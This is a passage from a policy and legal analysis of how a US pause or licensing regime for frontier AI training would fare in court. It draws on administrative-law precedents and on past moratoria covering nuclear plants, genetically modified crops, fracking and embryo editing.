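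The statute would still need to give the secretary an intelligible principle to follow. If the secretary could also define frontier models, lowering the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^22 would cover far smaller developers, and a court might treat that as a new major question. An open pause with a threshold in the statute avoids the doctrine almost completely, because Congress itself prohibits the training and no agency has to claim that power.

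The explicit clause is legally the best option, but it may be the hardest to pass. People who helped negotiate the Telecommunications Act of 1996 write in the Brookings article that its ambiguities were essential for getting enough votes. The doctrine therefore weakens a halt that depends on the vagueness legislators use to avoid blame.

### Does the doctrine protect Congress or overrule it?

One complaint is that nobody can tell in advance what counts as a major question. Former employees of the FCC, the communications regulator, recall in a Brookings piece that companies about to lose under the agency's precedents always insisted that their case was extraordinary. They expect the same from anyone who wants to overturn an agency's decision, and they think a clearer standard could take decades of lawsuits.

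Kagan's more fundamental objection, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, is that Congress often uses broad words on purpose because it knows it cannot foresee every problem, and a court that demands specific words overrides that choice. Barrett supports a version of the doctrine but has a related worry that if the Constitution lets Congress give officials a power, judges have no obvious right to make Congress grant it in clearer words than an ordinary reading would require.

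Critics also suspect that judges use the doctrine selectively. According to a 2023 Brookings paper, the Court had used it only against the Biden administration. The tariff ruling partly answers this criticism because a Republican president lost, but three justices who had applied the doctrine against Biden declined to apply it against Trump, citing the exception for foreign affairs. Gorsuch makes the opposite accusation against Kagan's group, who had read broad statutes generously in the pollution and student-loan cases but read this one narrowly. Levin finds that unfair because judges regularly interpret some broad statutes more expansively than others.

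Gorsuch defends the doctrine as "pro-Congress". He argues that officials have a strong incentive to exploit loose wording, and that once a court lets them, Congress can hardly get the power back, because the president can veto any bill that takes it away and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. He adds that laws that had to win broad support in Congress tend to last, so people can plan their lives around them.

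Kagan's objection is strongest for the technical details of AI safety tests, which Congress cannot foresee. Requiring clear authorization from Congress is easier to justify for a complete halt, because Congress can decide whether to allow one without foreseeing those details.

The doctrine can also limit an official who wants to end a halt. In 1994 the Court refused to let the FCC abandon rate regulation for telephone companies under a power to "modify" its requirements. If Congress requires licences for frontier AI, a secretary who dislikes the law would have similar trouble exempting the whole industry under a power to modify the rules, but could still approve the applications one by one.

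## How courts treat standards that no firm can meet

Even if Congress clearly authorizes an agency to halt frontier AI, developers can sue over the safety standard itself, most obviously by arguing that no one can meet it. Power companies, carmakers, foundries and textile mills have all made that argument in American courts, and some won. The result has depended mainly on whether the statute required standards to be feasible.

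### Review for arbitrary decisions

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, gave reasons that fit it, and dealt with the main objections and alternatives, not whether they would have made the same choice. They consider only the reasons the agency gave when it decided, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision with new ones in court.

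*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a federal rule that required either airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Nearly all carmakers planned to use belts that drivers could detach, so the government decided the rule would do little good and withdrew it. The Supreme Court ruled against the withdrawal because the government had never explained why it did not simply require airbags.

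Agencies must also answer contrary evidence, but they do not need certainty. When OSHA, the workplace safety agency, tightened its limit on silica dust, business groups argued that the old limit was working because recorded deaths from the lung disease silicosis had fallen from 1,065 in 1968 to 123 in 2007. OSHA replied that death certificates named the disease for only 14% of people with confirmed silicosis. The D.C. Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, accepted this answer and let OSHA rely on studies whose flaws the agency had acknowledged. Mondaq's *Circuit Court Finds OSHA Failed to Adequately Explain the Crystalline Silica Standards* (2017) reported that OSHA lost on a smaller point because it had not adequately explained why it left out protections for workers whose doctors advise them to stop working around silica.

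An AI agency could therefore act on incomplete evidence of misalignment. It would still have to address METR's October judgement that the risk from Anthropic's models was most likely low, because developers would cite it.

Courts review refusals of individual applications in the same way. Since 2009, makers of new tobacco products have had to show the FDA that selling them is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA refused applications for more than a million flavoured e-cigarette products, and two companies argued that it had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, though it sent back a question about the FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans. The ruling suggests that a long run of refusals is not arbitrary in itself, although this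 was not a complete halt because the FDA had approved some tobacco-flavoured products.

### Clean air rules that could close a power company

Union Electric supplied electricity to St. Louis from three coal-fired plants that exceeded Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. The company said that low-sulphur coal had become too scarce and expensive, and that nobody had invented reliable equipment for removing the gas. The equipment on the market would cost more than $500 million to install and over $120 million a year to run.

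In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the EPA could not reject Missouri's plan as infeasible. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA "shall approve" a state's plan that meets eight criteria, and feasibility was not one of them. Congress had mentioned available technology elsewhere in the law, so the justices treated the omission as deliberate. A state could force companies to develop new technology "or lose a certain industry if attainment is not possible". The Court added in a footnote that no plan is literally infeasible, because a company can always shut down. An AI developer that cannot get a licence can also shut down.

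Justice Lewis Powell agreed that this was what Congress had written, but thought that legislators who foresaw a blackout in a large city would have chosen differently. He assumed that some official would find a way to keep the plants running. The law did allow some relief, since Missouri could grant exemptions and the EPA could consider a company's difficulties when it set a compliance deadline.

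The precedent helps an AI agency less than it seems to, because the Supreme Court was protecting a choice that Congress had left to the states. It did not decide whether the EPA must consider feasibility when it writes a plan itself. That issue soon arose in a case about the Bunker Hill smelter in Idaho (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). Idaho had required the company to capture 72% of its sulphur dioxide, the most the state thought current technology allowed, and the EPA substituted its own rules. This time the judges examined whether the technology was feasible and sent the matter back to the EPA.

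### Workplace limits that may close a firm but not an industry

OSHA has less freedom to set standards that no firm can meet, because its statute requires it to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". During the 1970 debate over the law, Senator Peter Dominick warned that a requirement of complete safety could "close every business in this nation". The final text kept the feasibility limit.

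In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court read "feasible" to mean "capable of being done". OSHA therefore did not have to show that the benefits of its dust limits justified the costs. But it could not set a limit that the industry was unable to meet, and it had already rejected a union's proposal for a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic metre instead of 200 because the industry lacked the technology.

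Lower courts apply two tests to OSHA limits. To show that a limit is technologically feasible, OSHA needs evidence of a reasonable possibility that a typical firm can meet it in most of its operations. To show that it is economically feasible, OSHA has to estimate the costs and show that they probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. A limit can pass both tests and still bankrupt some firms, especially those that have lagged behind their competitors.

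According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980), the court upheld OSHA's 1978 limit on lead in workplace air for lead smelters and battery makers. It sent the limit back for pigment makers because OSHA had cited no evidence that the controls would work there, and for shipbuilders and carmakers because OSHA had not shown that they could install the controls within one year. For many smaller industries, OSHA had relied on a consultant's report that the agency itself considered fatally flawed. Six industries were still contesting OSHA's new findings when the D.C. Circuit (1991) ruled on them.

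OSHA can also set limits "never attained anywhere" if it gives firms enough time and has good evidence that they can develop the technology. This is called technology-forcing. Most fracking companies could not meet the new silica limit in 2016, so OSHA gave them five years. It cited vendors with products in development and an inventor who had developed a dust-control system in only three years. The D.C. Circuit found this evidence sufficient.

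An AI agency would struggle to produce similar evidence. If it required developers to confidently rule out misalignment within five years, it would need experts who could describe a method likely to work by then. Cotra found that there are no settled methods even for measuring misalignment. Under a statute with OSHA's wording, the standard would probably fail the technological test.

The outcome of the economic test is less certain. The agency could argue that developers would survive by selling the models they already have. Developers would answer that their industry is building new models, and that a standard nobody can meet would end it. Congress could settle this argument by defining the industry in the statute.

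### The 1975 car standards

The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 required carmakers to cut two pollutants by at least 90%, starting with the 1975 model year. Carmakers could get a one-year suspension if they met certain conditions, including showing that the technology was not available. Five companies applied in 1972, and the EPA refused.

Only one car among hundreds of test vehicles had met the limits, and it had not been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which cars had to stay within them. The EPA still predicted that the big three carmakers could comply. For Ford and Chrysler, it multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to estimate them at 50,000. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5, but the EPA used about 0.8 for Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons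 per mile at 4,000 miles, the academy's factor would give 0.75 grams at 50,000 miles, above the limit of 0.41, and the EPA's would give 0.24, below it.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal agreed that the EPA could forecast future technology, but required it to show that its method was reliable because the actual test data weighed against its forecast. The EPA had never explained why emissions would fall, and it had assumed that a catalytic converter tested mainly in Fords would work equally well in General Motors cars. The court sent the decision back to the EPA, which granted the suspension that year with weaker interim limits.

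Leventhal also compared the harm that two possible mistakes would do. Suspending the limits unnecessarily would add a modest amount of pollution for one year. Wrongly refusing to suspend them could disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. It might even hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead on emissions, if the EPA relaxed the limits after Ford had spent money to meet them. Because a wrong refusal would do more harm, the EPA had to justify its forecast.

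The same reasoning could favour an AI agency. If wrongly approving a model could cause a catastrophe, while wrongly refusing one would delay its developer by a year, wrongly approving is the more serious mistake. Developers would answer that the catastrophe is speculative and the delay certain. The agency would also not have to predict that anyone could comply, as the EPA had to, unless the statute made feasibility a condition.

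### How the statute's wording decides

| What Congress wrote | What the courts required | Likely result if no AI developer can comply |
|---|---|---|
| The agency "shall approve" a state plan that meets listed criteria | No inquiry into feasibility | The standard survives |
| A suspension if technology is "not available" | A reliable forecast before refusing one | Developers get the suspension |
| Protection "to the extent feasible" | Evidence that a typical firm can comply and the industry will survive | The standard fails |
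| An additive that causes cancer "shall be deemed unsafe" | A ban, however small the risk | The standard survives, and the agency cannot soften it |

A broader word such as "appropriate" can require an agency to consider costs even if Congress does not mention them. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the law let the EPA regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA declined to consider costs when it made that finding. It later estimated the costs at $9.6 billion a year and the direct benefits it could quantify at $4 million to $6 million a year. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ignoring the costs was unreasonable. An AI agency told to set "appropriate" standards would therefore have to consider what a halt would cost.

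### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause shows what happens when Congress writes a zero-risk rule. The original 1958 version covers food additives. As Merrill quotes it, no additive is safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress added a nearly identical clause for colour additives in 1960. The FDA's ordinary test was much milder, requiring "reasonable certainty of no harm", which never meant zero risk, according to Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985).

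In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception for two dyes used in cosmetics. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a scientific panel estimated the lifetime risk to a person at no more than one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. Eating one peanut every 250 days, with a natural toxin at its permitted level, carries a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million. The FDA approved the dyes, arguing that the law does not apply to trivial risks.

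The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Williams (1987) accepted that the risks were trivial but enforced the clause "with some reluctance". FDA scientists could decide whether an additive caused cancer, but they had no discretion once they found that it did. In 1960 Congress had heard and rejected proposals to let officials permit tiny amounts. The health secretary at the time had promised to ask Congress for that power if scientists ever found a safe dose.

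Williams pointed out that the clause could make people less safe. A cosmetics maker that could not use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that was twice as dangerous because it was toxic in some other way. A zero-risk standard for new AI models could have a similar effect if it kept customers on older models with worse safeguards.

Something similar happened with pesticides. The EPA tried to allow trivial residues of four cancer-causing pesticides in processed food, but a federal appeals court blocked this in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). In 1996, with no votes against in the House, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

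The clause still applies to dyes. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and ingestible drugs because the dye causes cancer in male rats. Shaheen expects manufacturers to argue for a trivial-risk exception now that courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes. The end of deference seems unlikely to help them much, since the 1987 court had already rejected the FDA's reading and followed the plain words of the statute.

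Courts would probably uphold an absolute rule for frontier AI too, and officials could not quietly relax it. However, food companies could usually do without a banned additive, while an AI developer might have no alternative if every sufficiently capable model carried some risk.

### When the official reason is contrived

An agency can give a reasonable explanation and still lose in court if the explanation isn't the real one. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

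In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the evidence could support adding a citizenship question to the census. But a 5–4 majority rejected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add it because his explanation, that the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived". Ross could have tried again with his real reason, but the government was running out of time to print the forms and dropped the question.

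Roberts also wrote that an official may have unstated motives. Courts normally look only at the agency's record and allow a search for hidden motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. So an AI administrator who had always wanted a halt could still defend a standard based on a sincere fear of catastrophe. But an administrator who wanted to protect jobs and asked another office to supply a safety concern would be in Ross's position.

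A developer that proved pretext might still be unable to train. When a court throws out a workplace dust limit, firms can go back to the old one. But if a statute prohibits training without a licence, a court that throws out a licence refusal normally sends the application back to the regulator, and the developer can't train while it waits for another decision. The delay would prolong an AI halt, whereas the citizenship question failed because time ran out.

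### The Texas clinic rules

Judges can also test a safety rule by weighing its benefits against its burdens. A 2013 Texas law required doctors who performed abortions to have the right to admit patients to a hospital within 30 miles, and required clinics to meet the building standards for surgical centers. The number of clinics fell from about 40 to about 20, and the building standards would have cut it to seven or eight.

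Texas defended both rules as protecting women's health. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court struck them down 5–3 because they did little for patients' health and made abortion much harder to obtain. Texas could not name one woman whom the hospital rule would have helped get better treatment. The justices did not have to decide the legislators' real motive.

The 2016 decision no longer protects abortion clinics. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives no right to abortion, and federal courts now uphold abortion regulations if the legislature could have had a rational reason for them. The 2016 test would not have helped AI developers anyway, because it depended on a constitutional right, and courts have not recognised a right to train a model. A court would almost certainly find a rational reason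 for an AI safety statute.

### The record an AI agency would need

If Congress told an agency to license frontier models only when developers can confidently rule out misalignment, even if none can do so yet, Congress would have already decided that the standard need not be feasible. The agency would still have to defend its detailed rules and its license refusals in court.

The agency would need to explain how a frontier model could cause a catastrophe and why it set the limit at one level of risk instead of another. It should publish its methods before it decides. The carmakers saw the EPA's full technical analysis only after the EPA had refused to give them more time. One of the judges, David Bazelon, would have sent the case back for that reason alone, because he did not think judges could settle the technical disputes themselves.

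Alternatives to the standard would probably be the hardest issue for the agency. Developers would propose smaller training runs, independent monitors inside the company, or permission to train but not release. If the agency rejected these without explanation, it would repeat the mistake regulators made over airbags. It would also have to explain why customers are safer with the models already on sale than with new ones that might have better safeguards. If it approved one company's model on evidence it had found inadequate from another, it would have to justify the difference.

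The agency would be safest if it stated in the draft rule that it expected to refuse every current applicant and explained why a halt was better than the alternatives. Developers could then hardly claim that it had overlooked the effect on their industry or disguised a ban as a test. If it instead predicted that careful companies would qualify, it would need evidence, as the EPA did in 1973. Internal emails in which staff said that nobody could pass would then be very damaging.

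Because of the major questions doctrine, this openness is safe only if Congress has clearly authorized a halt.

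## Earlier halts in nuclear power, crops, drilling and gene editing

Governments have stopped other technologies both by passing laws and by withholding approvals, and some of those halts have lasted for decades. In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s without a formal decision. New York withheld permits for high-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, and later banned the practice. Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release gas. Since late 2015 a clause in US spending law has kept the FDA from considering trials that would make heritable changes to human embryos.

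| | Nuclear plants (California) | Modified crops (EU) | Fracking (New York) | Embryo editing (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Legislature | Some member governments and the European Commission, informally | Governor's administration, then the legislature | Congress |
| What officials said in public | Waste makes nuclear power a financial risk | At home: wait for stricter rules. In the trade case: there is no halt | First: study it. Later: it is too risky | A safeguard until other committees act |
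| What the halt depended on | A federally approved disposal method | New EU laws | A finished review; since 2020, a statute | Renewal every year |
| Length | 50 years so far | About four years, by the trade panel's dates | 18 years so far | 11 years so far |
| Main challenge | Utilities sued and lost | Exporting countries complained and won | Landowners and a gas company's trustee sued and lost | No known lawsuit |
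| How it ended | Still in force | Officials resumed decisions on applications | Still in force | Still in force |

### California's wait for a nuclear waste site

Utilities in California need a certificate from the state's Energy Commission to build a power plant. Under the 1976 law, the commission cannot certify a new nuclear plant until it finds that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanently disposing of high-level waste, including used reactor fuel. The commission must report that finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it within 100 legislative days. If the commission then repeats the finding, the legislature can cancel it by statute.

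This is an open pause, and California can repeal the law at any time. Unless it does, the pause ends only with an approval that only the federal government can give.

Legislators passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, an initiative on the June 1976 ballot. Proposition 15 would also have barred new plants until there was a permanent way to dispose of waste, but it cited the threat to California's land and people, whereas an Assembly committee had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Voters rejected Proposition 15, and the law took effect.

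California's stated reason for the moratorium mattered because federal law does not let states regulate nuclear safety. Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that California had done so. A district court agreed in 1980, but an appeals court reversed the decision the next year. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the moratorium. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the outcome surprised many observers.

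Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that a moratorium based on safety would have been invalid, but he accepted California's economic explanation. Used fuel was filling the storage pools at reactors, and a plant that ran out of room might have to close. Nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the federal government chose a method.

The utilities doubted this, pointing out that any federally approved method would lift the moratorium, however expensive it was, and that related California laws mentioned safety. White declined to look for the state's "true motive". He wrote that one legislator may vote for a bill for reasons that scores of others do not share, and that the search would be pointless anyway because a state could stop nuclear construction by refusing each plant on economic grounds.

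The economic problem was real, since federal studies warned that some reactors might have to close by the mid-1990s for lack of storage. But California's lawyers also had a strong incentive to stress it. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have removed that incentive by letting a state refuse nuclear plants for any reason, including fear of a meltdown. Congress could create the same incentive for AI if it barred states from regulating the safety of AI models but left them in charge of electricity. A state that feared a catastrophe could then block data centers and cite only higher power bills.

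The 1983 ruling helps supporters of an open pause because the Court would not examine the motives of a whole legislature. In the 2019 census case, by contrast, it rejected a cabinet secretary's stated reason as contrived. A pause that Congress passes should therefore be safer from charges of pretext than an agency's refusal to grant licences.

The utilities could also challenge the moratorium without first applying to build a plant. Planning one took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before filing a notice of intent to apply. The justices thought it unfair to make companies spend that much without knowing whether the moratorium was valid. But they refused to rule on a companion provision, which required the Energy Commission to decide plant by plant whether there was enough temporary storage, because nobody could know whether the commission would ever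 refuse a plant. Courts might also decline to rule if AI developers challenged a case-by-case licensing law before the first refusal.

### Why the moratorium has lasted 50 years

Congress nearly ended the moratorium in 1982 without solving the waste problem. Senator James McClure added a provision to a nuclear waste bill that would have declared that any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology had been met. The Senate adopted it without debate, but a House committee left it out, partly to avoid affecting the California case. Congress could likewise declare that AI developers have met a safety standard when they haven't.

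The federal government was supposed to start collecting used fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but technical problems, lawsuits and licensing delays held up the project. The Energy Commission has never found that the condition is met, according to *AB 2647* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of the latest attempt to change the law.

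Assemblymember Lisa Calderon filed that bill, AB 2647, in February 2026. It would have exempted reactor designs with a federal licence, effectively ending the moratorium (Nuclear News, *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium*, 2026). In April, days before its first committee hearing, legislators cut it back to a study of nuclear power's potential (Davis Vanguard, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the study into law in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026), but the moratorium is still in force.

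Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that California's lawmakers are now much less worried about storing used fuel than about getting all the state's electricity from clean sources by 2045. AI has added to the pressure by raising demand for power, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). The halt remains in place even though much of the worry behind it has faded. Opponents of new reactors still consider the original condition sensible because the cost of waste remains unknown, and they argue that solar, wind and batteries are cheaper.

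The moratorium also discouraged the research that California would need to reconsider it. Calderon says the state's energy agencies left nuclear power out of their 2021 models of a clean grid because new plants were illegal. AB 2647 explicitly allows agencies to study nuclear power despite the ban. An AI pause could include a similar clause, so that officials can keep studying what it would take to resume development safely.

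California's moratorium has lasted fifty years, but it was probably easy to keep for much of that time because American utilities ordered hardly any reactors for about three decades after 1978, even in states that allowed them. The law also exempted certain plants, including the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, which opened in the mid-1980s, still run, and produced more than 8% of the electricity generated in the state last year. An AI pause, by contrast, would have to hold back companies that urgently want to build.

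### Europe's undeclared halt on modified crops

In the European Union, a company needs official approval to sell a genetically modified crop. Approvals stopped in the late 1990s, although no EU institution formally decided to stop them. According to the case summary *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, either five member governments or the European Commission, or both, were blocking applications.

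European politicians were fairly open at home about the reason for the halt. Protests had led large food retailers to remove modified ingredients from their own-brand products. According to Murphy and Levidow's *Introduction*, politicians made clear in 1999 that approvals would not resume until new laws restored public confidence. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, likewise treat the halt as a political decision to wait for stricter rules, including rules on labelling and tracing ingredients.

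But when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, the EU's lawyers "categorically denied" that there was a moratorium. A statute would have been hard to deny, because the complainants could have shown it to the judges.

In September 2006 the WTO panel rejected the denial and found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade office's (USTR's) page on the case. The complaining countries had said the halt began in October 1998. The panel ruled only on the period up to August 2003, when the WTO set it up, so the halt did not necessarily end then.

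The panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay", which WTO rules on health and safety measures prohibit. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint. But it did not find that the general halt had broken the rules requiring scientific evidence and risk assessment.

Some European countries had also openly banned particular crops that the EU had already approved. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the panel struck down these bans because the governments had not based them on adequate risk assessments. Governments that announced a ban therefore had to defend their science, while officials who let applications sit had to defend only the delay. This creates an unfortunate incentive to delay rather than ban openly. In American courts, by contrast, a clear statute is usually the safest basis for a halt.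 If the United States stopped approving foreign AI products, its lawyers would have to consider both WTO rules and American law.

Winning the case did little to help the exporters. The panel was supposed to finish in about six months but took three years, and its report was by far the longest in WTO history, according to *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007). The EU did not appeal, and the European Commission called the ruling obsolete because new rules were coming into effect. By then the EU had decided on 10 applications since the case began and was reviewing more than 30 others, as CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reported.

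The EU promised to comply by November 2007 and then got more time. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European trade, but the two sides suspended the dispute over retaliation a month later, and USTR lists the case as pending. In 2015 the EU gave its member countries the right to ban the growing of modified crops in their own territory for reasons such as farm policy, which let governments do openly much of what they had previously done by delay.

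This case suggests that concealed halts don't always fail. The EU lost in court and its denial of the halt looked foolish, but politicians got several years without approvals and the stricter laws they had wanted. The domestic public had also heard the real reason, so the halt was less deceptive than the imagined senator's licensing bill.

### New York's review, ban and statute

New York's halt began as an environmental review. The state had studied the effects of gas drilling in 1992, but that study had not covered significant harm that high-volume fracking could cause, according to the state Department of Environmental Conservation's *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015). In 2008 Governor David Paterson ordered a new review, and the department issued no permits for high-volume fracking during the review.

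The state had officially made no decision about whether to allow fracking, but every year of study had the same effect on drillers as a ban. The department published drafts in 2009 and 2011 and received more than 260,000 public comments, according to Babst Calland's *New York Issues Final Environmental Review on High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing*. The 2011 draft would have allowed drilling in much of the gas region with restrictions, which suggests the review did not begin as a disguised ban.

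A delay is hard to challenge because there is no decision to appeal. A landowners' group and the trustee of a bankrupt gas company sued to make the state finish its review. In July 2014 a judge dismissed their cases, ruling that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring such a claim.

In December 2014 New York's health department recommended prohibiting high-volume fracking, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced at a cabinet meeting that it would do so. Cuomo had won re-election six weeks earlier, so voters who cared about fracking had cast their ballots without knowing what the administration would decide, even after six years of waiting.

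The announcement changed the official answer on fracking from "not yet" to "no", but it was not yet legally binding. The environment department published its final review in May 2015 and a formal findings statement on June 29. NRDC's *It's Official* (2015) describes the statement as the last legal step after nearly seven years. Earthjustice's *It's Official* quotes the passage in which the department chose what environmental reviews call the "No Action alternative" rather than expressly creating a new prohibition. The department explained that this choice meant fracking would be prohibited.

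The department's reasoning was close to affirmative safety, because it counted uncertainty against the drillers. NRDC's *New York State's Fracking Ban Is Official* reports that the department concluded that even extensive precautions could not adequately prevent the harm, and that "significant uncertainty" remained about the risk to public health. An article in the National Law Review criticised the health claims as vague and unquantified, and objected that many of the supposed effects were only "possible". An AI agency that refused licences because nobody could rule out misalignment would face the same criticism, and could reply, as New York could, that the lack of numbers was part of the problem.

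In 2020 the legislature wrote the ban into state law as part of the budget. Until then a new governor could have appointed a commissioner who reopened the review, heard new evidence and reached a different conclusion. Now only another statute can lift the ban. Legislators had also finally taken responsibility for it, though the industry had already given up on New York and the vote carried little political risk.

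The statute was easier to get around than the department's discretion because it defined high-volume fracking as using at least 300,000 gallons of water. A company proposed to use carbon dioxide instead, and the legislature had to pass another law in 2024 to stop it. AI developers would look for similar gaps in a pause on training runs above 10^25 operations, for example by training more capable models with fewer operations. A licensing agency could respond more quickly, but only because it would have more power to decide what the law covers.

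### The embryo clause in the spending bill

A company that wants to test a new drug or biological treatment on people normally applies to the FDA and can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. Congress used this procedure to stop trials of heritable embryo editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants could inherit.

The clause bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application for such a trial. The application is "deemed to have not been received", in wording quoted by the Southern Baptist advocacy group ERLC (2023), so the 30 days never begin and the trial can never legally start. The company gets no refusal it could appeal, no list of missing evidence and no opinion on whether its treatment is safe.

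Applications go unanswered under this halt because Congress required it in a published statute, not because officials stalled. The clause also leaves no room for a safety standard, since even perfect evidence would be useless if the FDA could not read it.

The clause has been in the agriculture spending bill, which also funds the FDA, since fiscal year 2016, according to Yellowhammer News' *Aderholt moves to continue ban on FDA approving embryo gene editing research*. Each spending law lasts one year, so the halt would lapse if Congress left the clause out, but Congress has kept renewing it. The 2026 version is Section 734, according to ERLC (2025), and FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports the same section in the House bill for 2027.

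House Democrats came close to dropping the clause in 2019. Sanford Bishop, who chaired the subcommittee, was torn about it and left it out of the draft bill. About two weeks later Representative Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, proposed restoring it. Roll Call (2019) reported that Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that the clause "amounted to a blanket denial" regardless of the merits of each application. But she and Bishop accepted the amendment. Bishop had come to see the clause as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy wrote a proper law. They still haven't written one, and the clause is in its eleventh year.

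The committee restored the clause by voice vote, according to Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. A voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so although the clause is public, voters can't tell from the record which members to thank or blame for it. Biopolitical Times, an advocacy site that supported the ban, covered the episode in *What Rider?* and warned readers that they would be tempted to skip the article.

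A little-debated clause can also reach further than expected. The FDA reads the gene-editing clause as blocking trials of mitochondrial replacement, which replaces faulty energy-producing parts of an egg or embryo to prevent some inherited diseases. Britain allows the technique under licence. A full debate on a separate bill might have produced an exception, or a clear decision not to make one.

### Openness and endurance

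A halt is open only if its text is public and the public knows about it, and some halts meet only one of these conditions. The embryo clause is explicit, but few people know about it. Europe's halt on modified crops had no text, yet Europeans who followed the news knew about it and broadly knew why. A pause on AI training would get far more attention than the embryo clause, even as one paragraph in a spending bill, because the companies it stopped would publicize it. But sponsors who hid it there would deserve some of the same suspicion as sponsors of a safety standard that no one can meet.

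Because California wrote its halt into law, utilities could challenge it more easily and got a final answer within five years, though the law also made the halt harder to defeat. In New York, people who wanted a decision could not get one from a court while the review continued. In Europe, exporters had to prove that a halt existed before they could win. Developers who expect to lose in court might prefer an open pause, since they would know the outcome sooner and could plan around it.

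The three halts that now rest on a statute are all still in force, while the undeclared European one ended after a few years. The statutes may not explain the difference, since the European politicians had promised to resume approvals once they had new rules, and New York's halt had already lasted 12 years when the legislature voted for it. Each of the three surviving halts will end only if someone acts, whether by building a waste site, passing a repeal or striking a familiar clause from a bill. In all three cases, the people who would gain from ending the halt have so far been too few or too divided to do so.

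These four cases are also hand-picked, and halts that lasted for years are easier to find than those that collapsed within months. Statistics on repeal give a better idea of how long a typical halt lasts. The stakes differ too. Fracking mainly threatens people who live near the wells, and a mistaken ban deprives the state of some income and jobs. Frontier AI could do far more harm and far more good, so both sides would fight much harder over halting it.

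California and New York could also buy energy from other states that they would not let companies produce at home. Utilities in California own part of a nuclear plant near Phoenix that sends electricity to the state, and New Yorkers heat their homes with gas from fracked wells in Pennsylvania. If the United States halted AI training alone, Americans could still use foreign models. But foreign development would defeat much of the halt's purpose, because a catastrophic model built abroad could harm Americans as easily as one built in the United States.

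No rival in these cases was developing the technology nearly as fast as AI is advancing. The United States kept approving modified crops during the European halt, and the difference in approvals disrupted trade but did not threaten Europe's security. When a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, few American politicians argued that the country had to catch up. The California utilities spent five years in court over plants that took more than a decade to plan, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. A five-year halt to American AI development would therefore give a rival time to train many generations of models, and Congress would face pressure to lift it long before the courts had finished.

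## How each kind of halt is reversed and how long it lasts

A president can end a halt on AI without a vote in Congress or a court case, by telling prosecutors to ignore a ban or replacing the official who refuses licences. How long a halt lasts depends largely on which methods can end it, and there are more ways to undo an agency standard than a statute.

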